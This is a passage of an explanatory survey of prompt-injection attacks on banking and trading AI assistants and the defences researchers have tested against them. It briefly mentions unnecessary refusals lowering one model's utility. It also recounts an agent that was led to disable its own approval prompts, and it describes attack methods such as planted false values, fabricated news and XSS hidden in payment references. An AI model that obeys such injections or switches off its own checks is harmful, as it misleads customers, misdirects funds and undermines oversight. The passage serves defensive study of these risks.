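A bank that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a second, smaller model in front of the main one. The filter receives the user's request and the untrusted text, and passes on a copy of the text without the injected instructions. When a tool returns structured data, software filters each field separately and rebuilds the structure.

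The filter needs the user's request because ordinary documents often contain instructions. An early version that didn't use the request stopped every AgentDojo attack in the test, but only by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless items on a to-do list. A request on an invoice for payment by 15 January would pose the same problem.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the main model and four styles of fixed attack. Without a defence, the most effective style succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time. With the filter, no style succeeded more than 1.2 per cent of the time, and utility fell only from 81.4 to 79.4 per cent. By comparison, a detector called DataSentinel cut utility to 36.6 per cent. Across three benchmarks, the filter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40 per cent to about 2 per cent. The researchers estimate that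 it adds less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to a task.

The 2 per cent figure applies to attackers who don't adapt. A strong adaptive attacker who knew about the filter succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent without a defence. Wang and colleagues describe this as an unrealistic worst case, since few attackers would know so much about the system.

The filter also poses a risk for financial documents because it writes the text out again instead of just deleting parts of it. Early versions sometimes invented an ending after removing an injection. The researchers trained the filter not to do this, but their benchmarks measured task completion, not whether the filter copied every number correctly.

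### A finance example

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a financial assistant while it works. Fixed rules score each user request for warning signs such as large amounts, pressure to act quickly and references to approvals that don't exist. Other rules score each proposed tool call. The higher of the two scores becomes the risk score for that step, and a judging model reviews the step before it runs. If the last five scores add up to more than 1.0, a stronger judge replaces the usual one.

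In one five-step attack, a user seeks approval for a suspicious invoice of 20 million yuan, and each step scores only 0.22. The total rises from 0.88 after four steps to 1.10 after five, which brings in the stronger judge. FinHarness also shows the assistant which rules a step has triggered, and in this case the assistant referred the request to a person.

Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on FinVault with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as the assistant. FinHarness reduced the number of successful attacks from 41 of 107 (38.3 per cent) to 16 (15.0 per cent). The assistant approved 39.3 per cent of legitimate requests with FinHarness, little changed from 41.1 per cent without it, though it was already failing to approve most of them. When the stronger judge reviewed every step, 8.4 per cent of attacks succeeded and the assistant approved 37.4 per cent of legitimate requests. Two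 other safeguards, which the researchers adapted for the test, let through less than 3 per cent of attacks but approved only 8.4 per cent of legitimate requests.

The researchers also ran 856 attacks of many types and compared FinHarness with a simpler check, in which GPT-4o mini judged every step. Overall, 20.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against FinHarness and 24.1 per cent against the simpler check, but the results varied widely by type:

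| FinVault's attack type | Attempts | Succeeded against FinHarness | Succeeded against the simpler check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 24 | 6 (25.0%) | 2 (8.3%) |
| Evasion | 24 | 8 (33.3%) | 6 (25.0%) |
| JSON injection (attacks in the form of structured data) | 24 | 2 (8.3%) | 0 |
| Parameter injection | 32 | 6 (18.8%) | 4 (12.5%) |
| Direct request | 24 | 7 (29.2%) | 6 (25.0%) |
| Information extraction | 24 | 1 (4.2%) | 0 |
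| Fabricated documents | 56 | 4 (7.1%) | 18 (32.1%) |
| Emotional manipulation | 16 | 3 (18.8%) | 10 (62.5%) |

FinHarness did better on attacks that rely on a convincing story, and worse on several that the simpler check could easily detect. A plausible reason is that it blocked fewer steps outright and left more decisions to the assistant. Several of the differences amount to one or two attacks in a single run, so only the larger ones are meaningful evidence. Jia and colleagues suggest adding a rule that rejects obvious attacks immediately. They didn't test FinHarness against an attacker who knows its rules, and FinVault doesn't cover indirect injection.

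### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how often the model withstood the company's automated attacker. The model's success rate per query against indirect injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, and it withstood 99.99 per cent of direct injections. OpenAI used the same general approach, called GPT-Red, to train and test the model, so the test may favour the kinds of attack the model has learned to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injection was already the easier problem for the previous generation.

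Anthropic also included injection tests in its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The Claude figures in the table are for two earlier models, Opus 5 (reported by The Decoder) and Opus 4.6 (reported by VentureBeat). Chen and colleagues list Google's October announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon among recent reports of substantial progress.

| Model | What the test counts | Attack success rate |
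|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Each query under indirect attack | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios in a web browser | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | At least one success in 15 attempts, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt on an assistant using a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At least one success in 200 attempts, same setting | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
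| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment | 0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models. Astra's 0.21 per cent is a rate per query, while Opus 5's 2.0 per cent is a rate per 15 attempts. If each query were an independent attempt, Astra's rate would grow to about 3.1 per cent over 15 queries, which is higher than Opus 5's. Even that comparison would be unsound, because the two companies used different attacks and tasks. The three settings for Opus 4.6 show how much a single model's rate can vary.

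The surrounding software also differs between tests. Chen and colleagues compare 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 with 8.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on DTaP, but each model ran in a different agent program.

A low attack rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. On AgentDyn's legitimate tasks, Opus 5 scored 70.0 per cent for utility and GPT-5.5 scored 83.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that unnecessary refusals accounted for much of Opus 5's lower score.

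### Repeated attempts and combined layers

An attacker needs only one success and can often try many times. The testers' transfer to a Bunq customer cost €0.02, so a hundred like it would cost €2. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With a success rate of 0.21 per cent, it is about 19 per cent after 100 attempts and 88 per cent after 1,000.

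Real attempts are not independent. At 17.8 per cent per attempt, the formula predicts that an attacker would almost certainly succeed against Opus 4.6 within 25 attempts, yet more than a fifth of attacks still failed after 200. Some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others, so repetition helps less than the formula predicts. On the other hand, an attacker can learn from each failure. Attackers who adapt to each defence have defeated many published ones, including some that performed well in fixed tests.

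Resistance can still make attacks more expensive. With SecPO, the average cost of a successful adaptive attack on Qwen rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That increase might deter someone trying to collect a $3 licence fee, but not someone trying to steal from a wallet holding $150,000.

Defenders reply that a system doesn't have to rely on a single defence. Suppose a filter misses 2 per cent of injections and the model obeys 1 per cent of those that get through. If the two fail independently, only 0.02 per cent of attacks succeed. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 63 per cent if the model were the only defence.

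However, a filter and a resistant model may fail on the same attacks. Wang and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, found that successful injections could look like a necessary step in the user's task. Text that misleads one language model in this way may well mislead another. The safeguards around Opus 4.6 helped, but attackers still succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1 per cent of the time.

A different kind of layer, such as a list of approved payees, should add more because persuasive wording can't affect it. Chen and colleagues argue that a model alone can be very robust, but they still recommend combining robust models with detectors and sandboxes (restricted environments for running software), since sandboxes have failed as well. A payee list would not have stopped the phishing message in Bunq's app or the false diagnosis. In both cases the harm was in the reply, so the model's own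 resistance matters much more.

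## Whether an attacker can still change what is calculated

The security argument for separate calculation holds for any given set of values in the tool call, but it doesn't address whether an attacker chose those values. Opinions therefore differ on how much the defence is worth. Supporters can argue that it leaves an attacker with only a few short fields, which software can check far more easily than prose. Sceptics can reply that one false value is often enough for a thief, and that the engine will produce a wrong answer from it even if the arithmetic is exact.

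Whether an attacker can still change what is calculated depends on where the values come from. When a customer asks about one of the bank's own deposits, the bank may already hold every value the calculation engine needs. When the customer asks the assistant to pay an invoice, most of the values come from the supplier. In share trading, the reason for the trade may come from something the assistant has read.

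### One wrong field in the deposit example

The deposit used earlier to explain CIFQA was 100,000 rupees for one year at 7 per cent, with quarterly interest, and the correct final balance was 107,185.90 rupees. Suppose the bank pays senior citizens 7.5 per cent, and the calculation function takes a customer category along with the amount and the term. The customer is 40 years old, but text in a document she has uploaded leads the model to enter "senior citizen". The function finds 7.5 per cent in the bank's rate table and returns

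100,000 × (1 + 0.075/4)^4 = 100,000 × 1.01875^4 = 107,713.59 rupees.

The calculation uses the bank's own formula and a rate the bank really pays, and the arithmetic is correct, but the answer is 527.69 rupees too high. An auditor who reruns the logged values will get 107,713.59 again, because rerunning the calculation checks the arithmetic but not whether the category is right.

The engine still limits what an attacker can change. Because the function looks up the rate, a false category can only move the customer from one genuine rate to another. The amount and the term are less restricted, and an account number in a payment function is hardly restricted at all. How much an attacker can do therefore depends on which fields the developers let the model fill in and how many values each field accepts.

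### Switching an action and changing a value

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 78 papers on attacks and defences and distinguishes action switching from parameter manipulation. In action switching, injected text makes the assistant call a different tool. In one example, a user wants to check an incoming refund and move the same amount into savings, but an injection makes the assistant pay a bill instead.

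In parameter manipulation, the assistant calls the right tool with a value the attacker has influenced. For example, a user asks the assistant to find a recent "Team Dinner" transaction and send half the cost to a colleague, but someone has planted a false correction in the data that changes the total. The assistant chooses the correct transfer tool and colleague, but sends half of the wrong total. Using a calculator would produce the same wrong amount, because it would also halve the false total.

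Wang and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted data turning into trusted data. This case fits that description, because a stranger may have written the total that becomes an argument in the payment call. It doesn't fit the usual description, in which data acts as an instruction.

The AgentPI benchmark has 200 cases, 40 for each of five attack types. Eight defences were tested on an assistant running GPT-4o mini. Progent, which enforces rules about tool use, and Melon, which checks whether a call serves the user's task, reduced action switching almost to zero. Against parameter manipulation, neither did much better than no defence. Both check whether a call is legitimate, and the transfer in the dinner case passes that test because the user did ask for one.

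The test used one small model from 2024, and none of the eight defences tracks where values come from, as CaMeL and FIDES do. The test is good evidence that checking actions isn't enough, but it doesn't show that checking values would fail. Progent protected against action switching but completed fewer than 30 per cent of the legitimate tasks.

Separate calculation should help against two of AgentPI's other attack types. In an example of the first, the user wants to transfer money only if the account holds more than $5,000. The balance field shows $100, but a text description in the same record falsely suggests that the condition is met. In an example of the second, the user wants to send a rebate to whichever client made the largest payment, and a planted note names the wrong client. If ordinary software compares the balance with $5,000, or sorts the payments by amount, the false text doesn't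 affect the answer. The dinner example could get the same protection if the model gave the engine a transaction number instead of a total, and the engine read the amount from the bank's record. Wang and colleagues didn't test an engine of this kind, but the reasoning suggests that the model should identify the record and leave code to read the number from it.

Benchmarks cover altered values less than hijacked actions. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classify injections along nine dimensions and apply the scheme to nine benchmarks. They call an attack "on-topic" if it concerns the subject of the user's request, and "content-only" if it changes values or wording but not the assistant's actions. An injection that changes the total in an invoice summary from $500 to $50 is both. AgentPI includes such cases, but Chang and colleagues find fewer in the other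 benchmarks. A low attack success rate on a typical benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that an assistant resists attacks that alter figures.

### Instructions that stay close to the task

A model might refuse an instruction that obviously departs from the user's request but still accept a small change to the answer. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test for this. In one of its banking tasks, the user asks for a recurring payment equal to what they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50.0. The ordinary attack is meant to make the assistant change the user's password. The near-task attacks keep the same tool and payee, but are meant to make the assistant schedule 51.0 instead of 50.0, or start the payment a day late.

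The researchers started with legitimate tasks from existing datasets. For each task, they gave a language model the request, the relevant documents and a correct answer. The model then wrote altered answers that kept most of the correct one but contained an error or something harmful. For each altered answer, it also wrote an instruction meant to produce it. Automated checks and human reviewers removed changes that would have been acceptable.

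The team ran three attacks of each kind on every case. They counted a case as a success for the attacker if at least one attack produced the intended deviation and the model hadn't made the same mistake without an attack. For tool calls, the tool and its key arguments, except free text, had to match the attacker's target exactly.

All seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were more vulnerable to the near-task attacks than to the ordinary ones, both in document tasks and when using tools. In document tasks, such as answering questions and writing summaries, near-task attacks had a success rate 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for incorrect answers and 1.7 to 17.3 points higher for harmful ones.

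The most striking result was for Meta-SecAlign-70B, against which ordinary attacks succeeded in 3.2 per cent of cases, harmful near-task attacks in 18.4 per cent and incorrect near-task attacks in 36.7 per cent. Meta-SecAlign also did poorly on the DTaP cases in which the injected request was close in subject to the user's own.

One possible reason is that the altered answers are more like what the model would have written anyway. Gong and colleagues compared the probabilities that Meta-SecAlign assigned to each target and to the correct answer. The typical gap was 53 to 74 per cent smaller for the near-task errors than for the ordinary attack targets, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

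These attacks are still instructions, so a model that ignored every instruction in untrusted text would resist them. The attack generator also knew the user's request and a correct answer. A stranger who writes a payment description rarely knows that much, though a supplier can safely guess that someone will ask an assistant to pay its invoice. However, the researchers fixed the attacks in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to a particular model. The percentages for document tasks do not measure how often attacks would alter payments.

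### False values of the right type

Type restrictions stop sentences from reaching the planning model but let false values through. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tested this weakness with 78 tasks for assistants that operate a computer through its screen. In each task, the attacker's value had the same type as the correct one. It might be a lookalike email address, the address of a malicious copy of some software, or the wrong version number.

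They compared an unprotected assistant with CaMeL-CUA, an adaptation of CaMeL, and with their own system, SA-CUA. Each ran with two different planning models.

| Assistant | Attack success rate, Qwen3.8-27B | Attack success rate, GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks completed under attack, Qwen3.8-27B | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 43.6% | 38.5% | 53.4% | 60.3% |
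| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 29.5% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 0% | 50.9% | 69.2% |

The attack rates for Qwen count an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while those for GPT-5.6 Luna come from single runs. CaMeL-CUA also restricts types and its attack rate was zero, but this is weak evidence that type restrictions stop false values. CaMeL-CUA mostly failed to extract data from the screen, so in many tasks it probably never had a false value to act on.

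SA-CUA completed far more of the tasks because it can check a value and then use it. As in the two-model pattern, the planning model at first receives only a placeholder. A component that never sees the value works out from trusted sources what it should be, which may be one exact answer, a short list or a pattern. Ordinary code then compares the value with what was expected. If they match, the planning model may read the value and act on it. An attacker can make this check fail, but can't use the value to persuade the system to pass it.

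The researchers also gave two commercial models, with their normal safeguards, ten hard tasks from several test sets. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by emailing a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how often attacks succeed, but the failures show that a capable model can still pick the wrong recipient.

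### What the author of an invoice can already do

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proposes testing whether an injection gives the attacker any power they didn't already have. A supplier, for example, can already put any account number it likes on its own invoice. This test is more useful than a rule that untrusted text must never influence a payment, because an assistant can't pay invoices without acting on what is written in them.

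The test compares the assistant with an imaginary reference assistant. Both follow the same plan and can read the same documents, but the reference never obeys an instruction in untrusted text. It treats such text only as data. For any run τ of an assistant, let TE(τ) be the list, in order, of the trusted inputs it received and the actions it took. Slightly simplified, the assistant has relative integrity if

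for every run τ whose course untrusted text can change, the reference has some run τ′ with TE(τ′) = TE(τ).

The reference may read different untrusted content in τ′, but it must receive the same trusted inputs. The condition excludes faults unrelated to the attacker. If a badly written plan pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what is in the invoice, that is a bug but not a vulnerability under relative integrity.

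In Dongol's example, a user asks the assistant to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The first four rows of the table are his four invoices, and the last two apply the same test to other cases. The final column is for the case where the bank allows payments only to approved payees, who include Bob but not Mallory.

| The invoice | What an obedient assistant does | Could the reference do the same? | Does the payee list stop it? |
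|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Pays Bob | Yes | No |
| Tells the assistant to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if the invoice named Mallory as payee | Yes |
| Asks for an extra £1,000 for Mallory | Makes two payments | No | Yes, it stops the extra payment |
| Asks the assistant to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No | No |
| Asks for a second payment to Bob | Pays Bob twice | No | No |
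| Asks for a higher amount for Bob | Pays Bob too much | Yes, if the invoice stated that amount | No |

Paying Mallory, in the second row, is a bad result, but it doesn't break relative integrity. Whoever wrote the invoice could have left out the instruction and put Mallory's account in the payee field, and the reference would have paid her too, so obeying the instruction doesn't let the attacker do anything new. The extra £1,000 does break relative integrity, because no invoice could make the reference pay twice.

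The plan pays whoever the invoice names, so a changed payee is a weakness in the plan. Making the model ignore injected instructions would not fix it. Dongol suggests adding a check to the plan, such as one that allows payments only to the user's contacts.

By the same reasoning, separate calculation can't protect the car loan if an attacker forges the finance company's whole letter and states a false balance. Even an assistant that never obeys injected instructions will pass that balance to the engine. In the shared-dinner case, however, a stranger may be able to write in a transaction's description without being able to change its amount. If the plan takes the amount from the bank's record, but text in the description makes the assistant use a different one, the assistant sends a sum the reference would never have sent. The attacker has then gained something new, which code that reads the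 amount directly would have prevented.

Dongol also analyses a banking attack from AgentDojo, in which a bill contains a request for an additional payment to the attacker. A payee list restores relative integrity against any injection that directs a payment to an account not on the list. It doesn't stop a second payment to a listed company. Revoking the payment tool as soon as the assistant reads the bill would prevent both kinds of payment, but the assistant then couldn't pay the bill.

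Dongol checked these results with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The results hold for simplified models of assistants, so a bank would still have to check that its real system meets the assumptions. One assumption is that the assistant can't switch off its own limits. GitHub Copilot's agent mode did not meet this assumption in 2025, when an injection in a source file could make the agent edit a settings file and turn off the approval prompts meant to restrain it.

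### False news and trading agents

A trading agent can make a bad decision without receiving a false number or an instruction. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested information injection on an agent that trades American shares. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, made each decision in a single call and had no tools. Its input contained prices, news, its current position and technical indicators (figures computed from past prices). It replied with a decision to buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares.

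Ordinary software had already computed the indicators, so part of the calculation was outside the model. The researchers added false information to the agent's news in 3,750 runs and injected instructions in another 3,000, across 15 shares. The false information succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the instructions 14 per cent. One of the four kinds of instruction tried to misuse tools, but the agent had no tools. Excluding that kind, the instructions succeeded 16 per cent of the time.

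An attack counted as successful if the added text changed the action or the number of shares the agent had chosen without it. Random variation doesn't explain the result, since 150 repeats with nothing added produced no changes. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the action changed, not just the number of shares.

Still, the criterion is broad, because a change of course might have been the right response if the news had been true. The 62 per cent therefore reflects both the agent's willingness to act on news, which its owner wants, and its inability to check that news. The 14 per cent is closer to a measure of disobedience. The comparison shows that a trader who tests an agent only with injected commands will miss a larger exposure, though it doesn't show that false news is 4.5 times as harmful.

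In a further 990 runs, each false report was meant to push the agent towards buying or selling. The agent changed its decision 543 times, and 87 per cent of those changes matched the intended action.

The researchers repeated five of the strongest attacks with larger models on five shares. The table shows results for two of the four kinds of false information in that test, and the average over all five attacks.

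| Model | False company news | False indicator values | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

False indicator values contradict the real ones in the agent's input, so a model could reject them by comparing the two. GPT-4o always rejected them, but GPT-5, a reasoning model, accepted them more than half the time. This comparison can't expose a false report about a company, because nothing in the agent's input contradicts it. Each figure is based on a small number of cases, and all three models are more than a year old, so the table does not reliably predict what current models would do.

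In these tests, a marker identified the added text as adversarial. The researchers also presented a dozen of the strongest false reports as ordinary headlines to four models from three companies. The models changed their decisions in 46 to 72 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had ignored the marked text every time, changed its decision in 46 per cent of runs without the marker.

The earlier test of Steward looks more reassuring, since its Portfolio Manager followed none of 30 attacks, some of which used a plausible false headline. But the two studies used different models and attacks, and Wang and Saxena counted any change of decision as a successful attack, so neither result refutes the other. Steward's fixed code would limit the size of an order prompted by false news, but it would not check whether the news was true.

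Using a team of agents greatly reduced successful attacks in one arrangement but made almost no difference in another. In the "star" arrangement, three analysts sent separate assessments to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader, and attacks succeeded 9 per cent of the time. In the "debate" arrangement, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds before the trader acted, and attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time, about the same as for a single agent. In every run of both arrangements, the false story appeared in the analysts' or the aggregator's output. The trader in the star arrangement received a cautious summary and usually declined to act on it, whereas the debate produced an apparent consensus around the story.

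The star result is promising but hard to interpret. On ordinary news, the star and the single agent made the same decisions for all eight shares in the test, but only one of those decisions was to trade. The comparison also included no true breaking news. A team that ignores a false report of a scandal might ignore a true one too, which would remove much of the reason for having an agent read the news.

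### Checking values before the engine uses them

Supporters of separate calculation can answer that the engine doesn't have to accept whatever the model sends. Four kinds of check could catch a false value, but each depends on something the engine can't supply.

The simplest defence is to take the value from an authoritative record. In the deposit example, the bank's code could look up the logged-in customer's category, so that the model never fills in that field and the uploaded document can't affect it. This assumes that the bank has a correct record and that it is the relevant one. If the customer is asking on behalf of her retired mother, her own category gives the wrong rate.

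SA-CUA extends the idea to values that an assistant finds on a screen, by comparing them with the user's instruction, a contact book or a public register. These sources must be outside the attacker's control, which isn't always possible. Seip and colleagues trust the software site GitHub for where to find a program, even though strangers can publish there, because many tasks would otherwise be impossible. Some values have no independent source. If a user wants a laptop with a particular feature, the seller's description may be the only evidence that a laptop has it. These gaps help explain why SA-CUA completed only about half of a set of harmless web tasks, while the unprotected assistant completed more than 90 per cent.

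News is harder to check against a record, because a true report often appears before any official filing. Wang and Saxena propose requiring agreement between independent news feeds, but they didn't test this. The feeds must be independent, because false items that imitated several agreeing sources within one feed succeeded 62 per cent of the time.

If values carry accurate labels of their source, the engine can detect that the customer category came from an uploaded document and not from the bank's records. Software can then refuse the value or look for a better source, if one exists. Labels and digital signatures show only where data came from. A signature can prove which company issued a statement but not that the statement is correct.

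Wang and colleagues suggest, as one future direction, a rule that lets untrusted data fill in a tool's arguments but not decide which branch of a plan to follow. This would keep many useful tasks possible, but by itself it would not stop the shared-dinner attack.

Range checks work only when harmful values look unusual. They take little effort, and they would catch a 70 per cent interest rate or a million-pound payment for dinner. They would miss the false customer category, because 7.5 per cent is a real rate and the final balance is only 0.5 per cent too high. They would also miss a recurring payment of 51 instead of 50.

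A limit can reduce the damage from an error it can't detect. In the trading tests, one false news item could lead the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. If code had limited any trade based on an unconfirmed report to a tenth of that buying power, the agent could have committed at most $2,000. Wang and Saxena recommend a limit of this kind but have not measured how well it works or how much profit it would cost when the news is true.

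The last check is to ask the user. Before calculating, the assistant's software could display "senior citizen, 7.5 per cent" and the document the category came from, and the 40-year-old customer would probably notice the mistake. The software should write this message itself, using the exact values it is about to send to the engine. The exact values matter because, as Dongol shows, if a user approves a payment tool in general, an injection can use that approval for the attacker's payment, but it cannot do this if the user approves only a specific payee and amount. Showing the source document helps only if the display includes everything the model received because, as Chang and colleagues point out, an instruction in a web page's code may reach the assistant without appearing on the page a person sees.

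Confirmation also works only if people keep reading the requests. Seip and colleagues doubt that they will, so SA-CUA involves the user only at the start, when it can send the task back if it doesn't describe the necessary values clearly enough to check them later. This works for a recipient or a piece of software, but less well for the car loan, because a customer who already knew the balance and the rate would have less reason to ask the assistant to find them.

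## Whether the correct figure reaches the reader and the payment order

The deterministic engine's result usually goes back to a language model. In Parekh and colleagues' CIFQA, for example, a model writes the final reply. Even when every value in the tool call is correct and the bank's code returns 107,185.90 rupees for the example deposit, the customer may still read a different figure, or the right figure next to bad advice. If the assistant can pay or trade, the result may also be used in an order.

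Supporters of separate calculation can reply that copying a number is much easier than calculating it, and tests show that current models copy digits well. Tests also show that these models often misstate what a figure means, which supports the sceptics' point that customers act on the whole reply, not just its digits.

### Correct digits with the wrong meaning

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models 540 questions about American company filings. The models chose the inputs and formulas and wrote the reports, while ordinary software searched the filings and evaluated the formulas. The digits and arithmetic matched the cited source for 99.0 per cent of the checkable figures from Claude Opus 5.5, 98.8 per cent from GPT-6 Astra and 95.2 per cent from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

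Some of these figures were still wrong answers. When asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. A filing lists that number for one firm in the group, but the group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares. Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". It affected 5.3 to 14.9 per cent of checkable figures, depending on the model, and accounted for most of the figures that failed any check. Nobody was attacking the models, and some of the errors arose because the search had missed relevant filings.

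An assistant can also report a figure that would be correct for a different customer. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested how assistants answer questions about Indian investment funds. In one case, an investor living outside India asked how much a sale would bring in. The fund had to withhold 16,484 rupees in tax, which left 536,350. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's status in all 15 runs of one test, but in 14 of them it repeated a calculation tool's figure for an Indian resident, which left out the tax. The researchers had picked this model because it failed in earlier trials. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the right answer every time.

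An agent can calculate a figure correctly and then misreport or misinterpret it. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers from financial agents. One agent correctly calculated that lower interest rates would reduce Citibank's pension expense by $6 million, then reported a $6 million increase. Another found that 43.3 per cent of Apple's lease obligations fell due after five years, called this the majority, and concluded that the company faced little short-term pressure on its cash. A language model classed only 2 of the 190 answers as errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity, but no person checked its classifications.

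Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the reply is false. On one set of planning tasks in *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 scored 83.5 for faithfulness to its source documents but 32.8 for covering the required steps. Leaving out the 30-day condition on the car-loan figure would be such an omission.

### Attacks on the reply

An attacker can exploit the same step. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a share analysis, and an injection led the model trained with Meta-SecAlign to add a false guarantee that the price would not fall below $50. The model trained with SecPO did not add it. As with the phishing message in Bunq's app, the attack didn't need to change a calculation.

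The reply can also do harm through the software that displays it. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in the assistant of an unnamed business bank. Such a flaw lets an outsider run code in a trusted web page. The testers hid code in an invoice and in the reference lines of 1-cent transfers. When the assistant repeated that text in its reply, the customer's browser ran the code inside the logged-in banking session. Only the bank's extra identity checks could then stop an attacker from emptying the account.

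The testers used their own company's account, and in the transfer demonstration they also typed some of the instructions into the chat. The bank fixed the flaw within two days of the report. A calculation engine could not have prevented the attack, because it exploited how the bank's website displayed the model's text.

### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

One way to protect a figure is to check it after the model has written the reply. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a method developed at the World Bank, with four steps:

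1. The data source issues a claim, which is a record containing an identifier, the value and its unit, and what the value measures, for whom and when.
2. The model writes its reply and puts each number in a tag that names the relevant claim.
3. A verifier, which is ordinary software outside the model, looks up the claim and compares its value with the number in the reply.
4. The display software adds a mark if the numbers match under the chosen policy, and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears without a mark.

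The strictest policy requires an exact match. A rounding policy accepts the number if

round_d(v̂) = round_d(v*),

where v̂ is the number in the reply, v* is the value in the claim and d is the number of decimal places. Other policies allow different units, such as thousands, or a margin of error if the model writes a word such as "about".

In Solatorio's demonstration, a user asks for the Philippines' economic growth rate in 2024. The data source returns 5.69201612823412 per cent, and the model writes 5.69. The verifier flags this under the exact policy but would accept it under a policy of rounding to two decimal places. Rounding to whole numbers would be too loose, because the verifier would then accept 6 per cent, which Solatorio's introduction gives as an example of a model misreporting this growth rate.

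In the deposit example, the engine's result would be the claim. If the model swapped two digits and wrote 107,158.90 rupees, the number would fail an exact check. An injection could tell the model to write "verified" beside the false figure, but the figure would still fail because the verifier ignores such words. Solatorio proves that a number receives the mark only if it matches its claim under the policy, and that any number without a valid claim stays unverified.

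These guarantees follow from the verifier's rules and do not show how useful the method is in practice. The method relies on models to tag their numbers. Solatorio reports no measured evaluation, only that early experiments found "reasonable recall" after prompting or light training. If a model often omits the tags, many correct figures will appear unmarked, and readers may start to ignore whether a figure is marked. Solatorio leaves a study of readers' behaviour to later work.

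The World Bank has released software for the method and suggests using it for balances, rates and forecasts in financial commentary. The method offers more protection than a citation. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* explains that a model can cite a genuine source and still misstate the number in it.

### What the mark leaves unchecked

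The verifier compares the number with the value in the claim but doesn't check the surrounding sentence. If a model put the Philippine growth rate, with its correct tag, in a sentence about Indonesia, the number would still receive the mark. A reader would have to open the claim's details to find the mistake. In a milder example from Solatorio's demonstration, the model describes the 2024 growth rate as "projected", although nothing in the record it retrieved identifies the figure as a projection.

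The mark also doesn't verify the values that went into a calculation. If a planted customer category leads the engine to return 107,713.59 rupees, that figure becomes the claim, and a reply that repeats it will pass.

The verifier cannot check advice. A reply could give a customer's balances correctly, with a mark beside each one, and then send the customer to a fake login page. The verifier would miss this because the instruction to log in contains no number to check. Solatorio warns that readers may take the marks as a guarantee of the whole answer. If they do, the marks could make false advice more convincing.

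Some systems check more than a figure's digits. In FinVerify, a model identifies the period, unit, source and definition behind a figure, and fixed rules then accept it, reject it or abstain. With figures from officially tagged company filings, the system accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions. With more varied answers from financial agents, 76.7 per cent of the claims it accepted were correct, compared with 56.4 per cent for a language model acting as judge. Finteract's three-engine assistant also checks the model's claims against company records.

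A language model can check answers more accurately when it is given a description of what the data means. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to check answers that included 44 mislabelled figures. It identified 23 of them when given the underlying data, and 40 when also given a description of each data field. Even with the descriptions, it accepted 42 of 52 answers based on an unstated interpretation of a vague question. It also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers. These checks could reduce ordinary errors considerably, but the tests didn't include an attacker trying to mislead the checker.

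### A trade with correct arithmetic and the wrong risk

Mistakes matter more when an assistant can trade. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) illustrates this with options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, by a certain date. The seller receives a payment and must buy the shares if the buyer uses that right.

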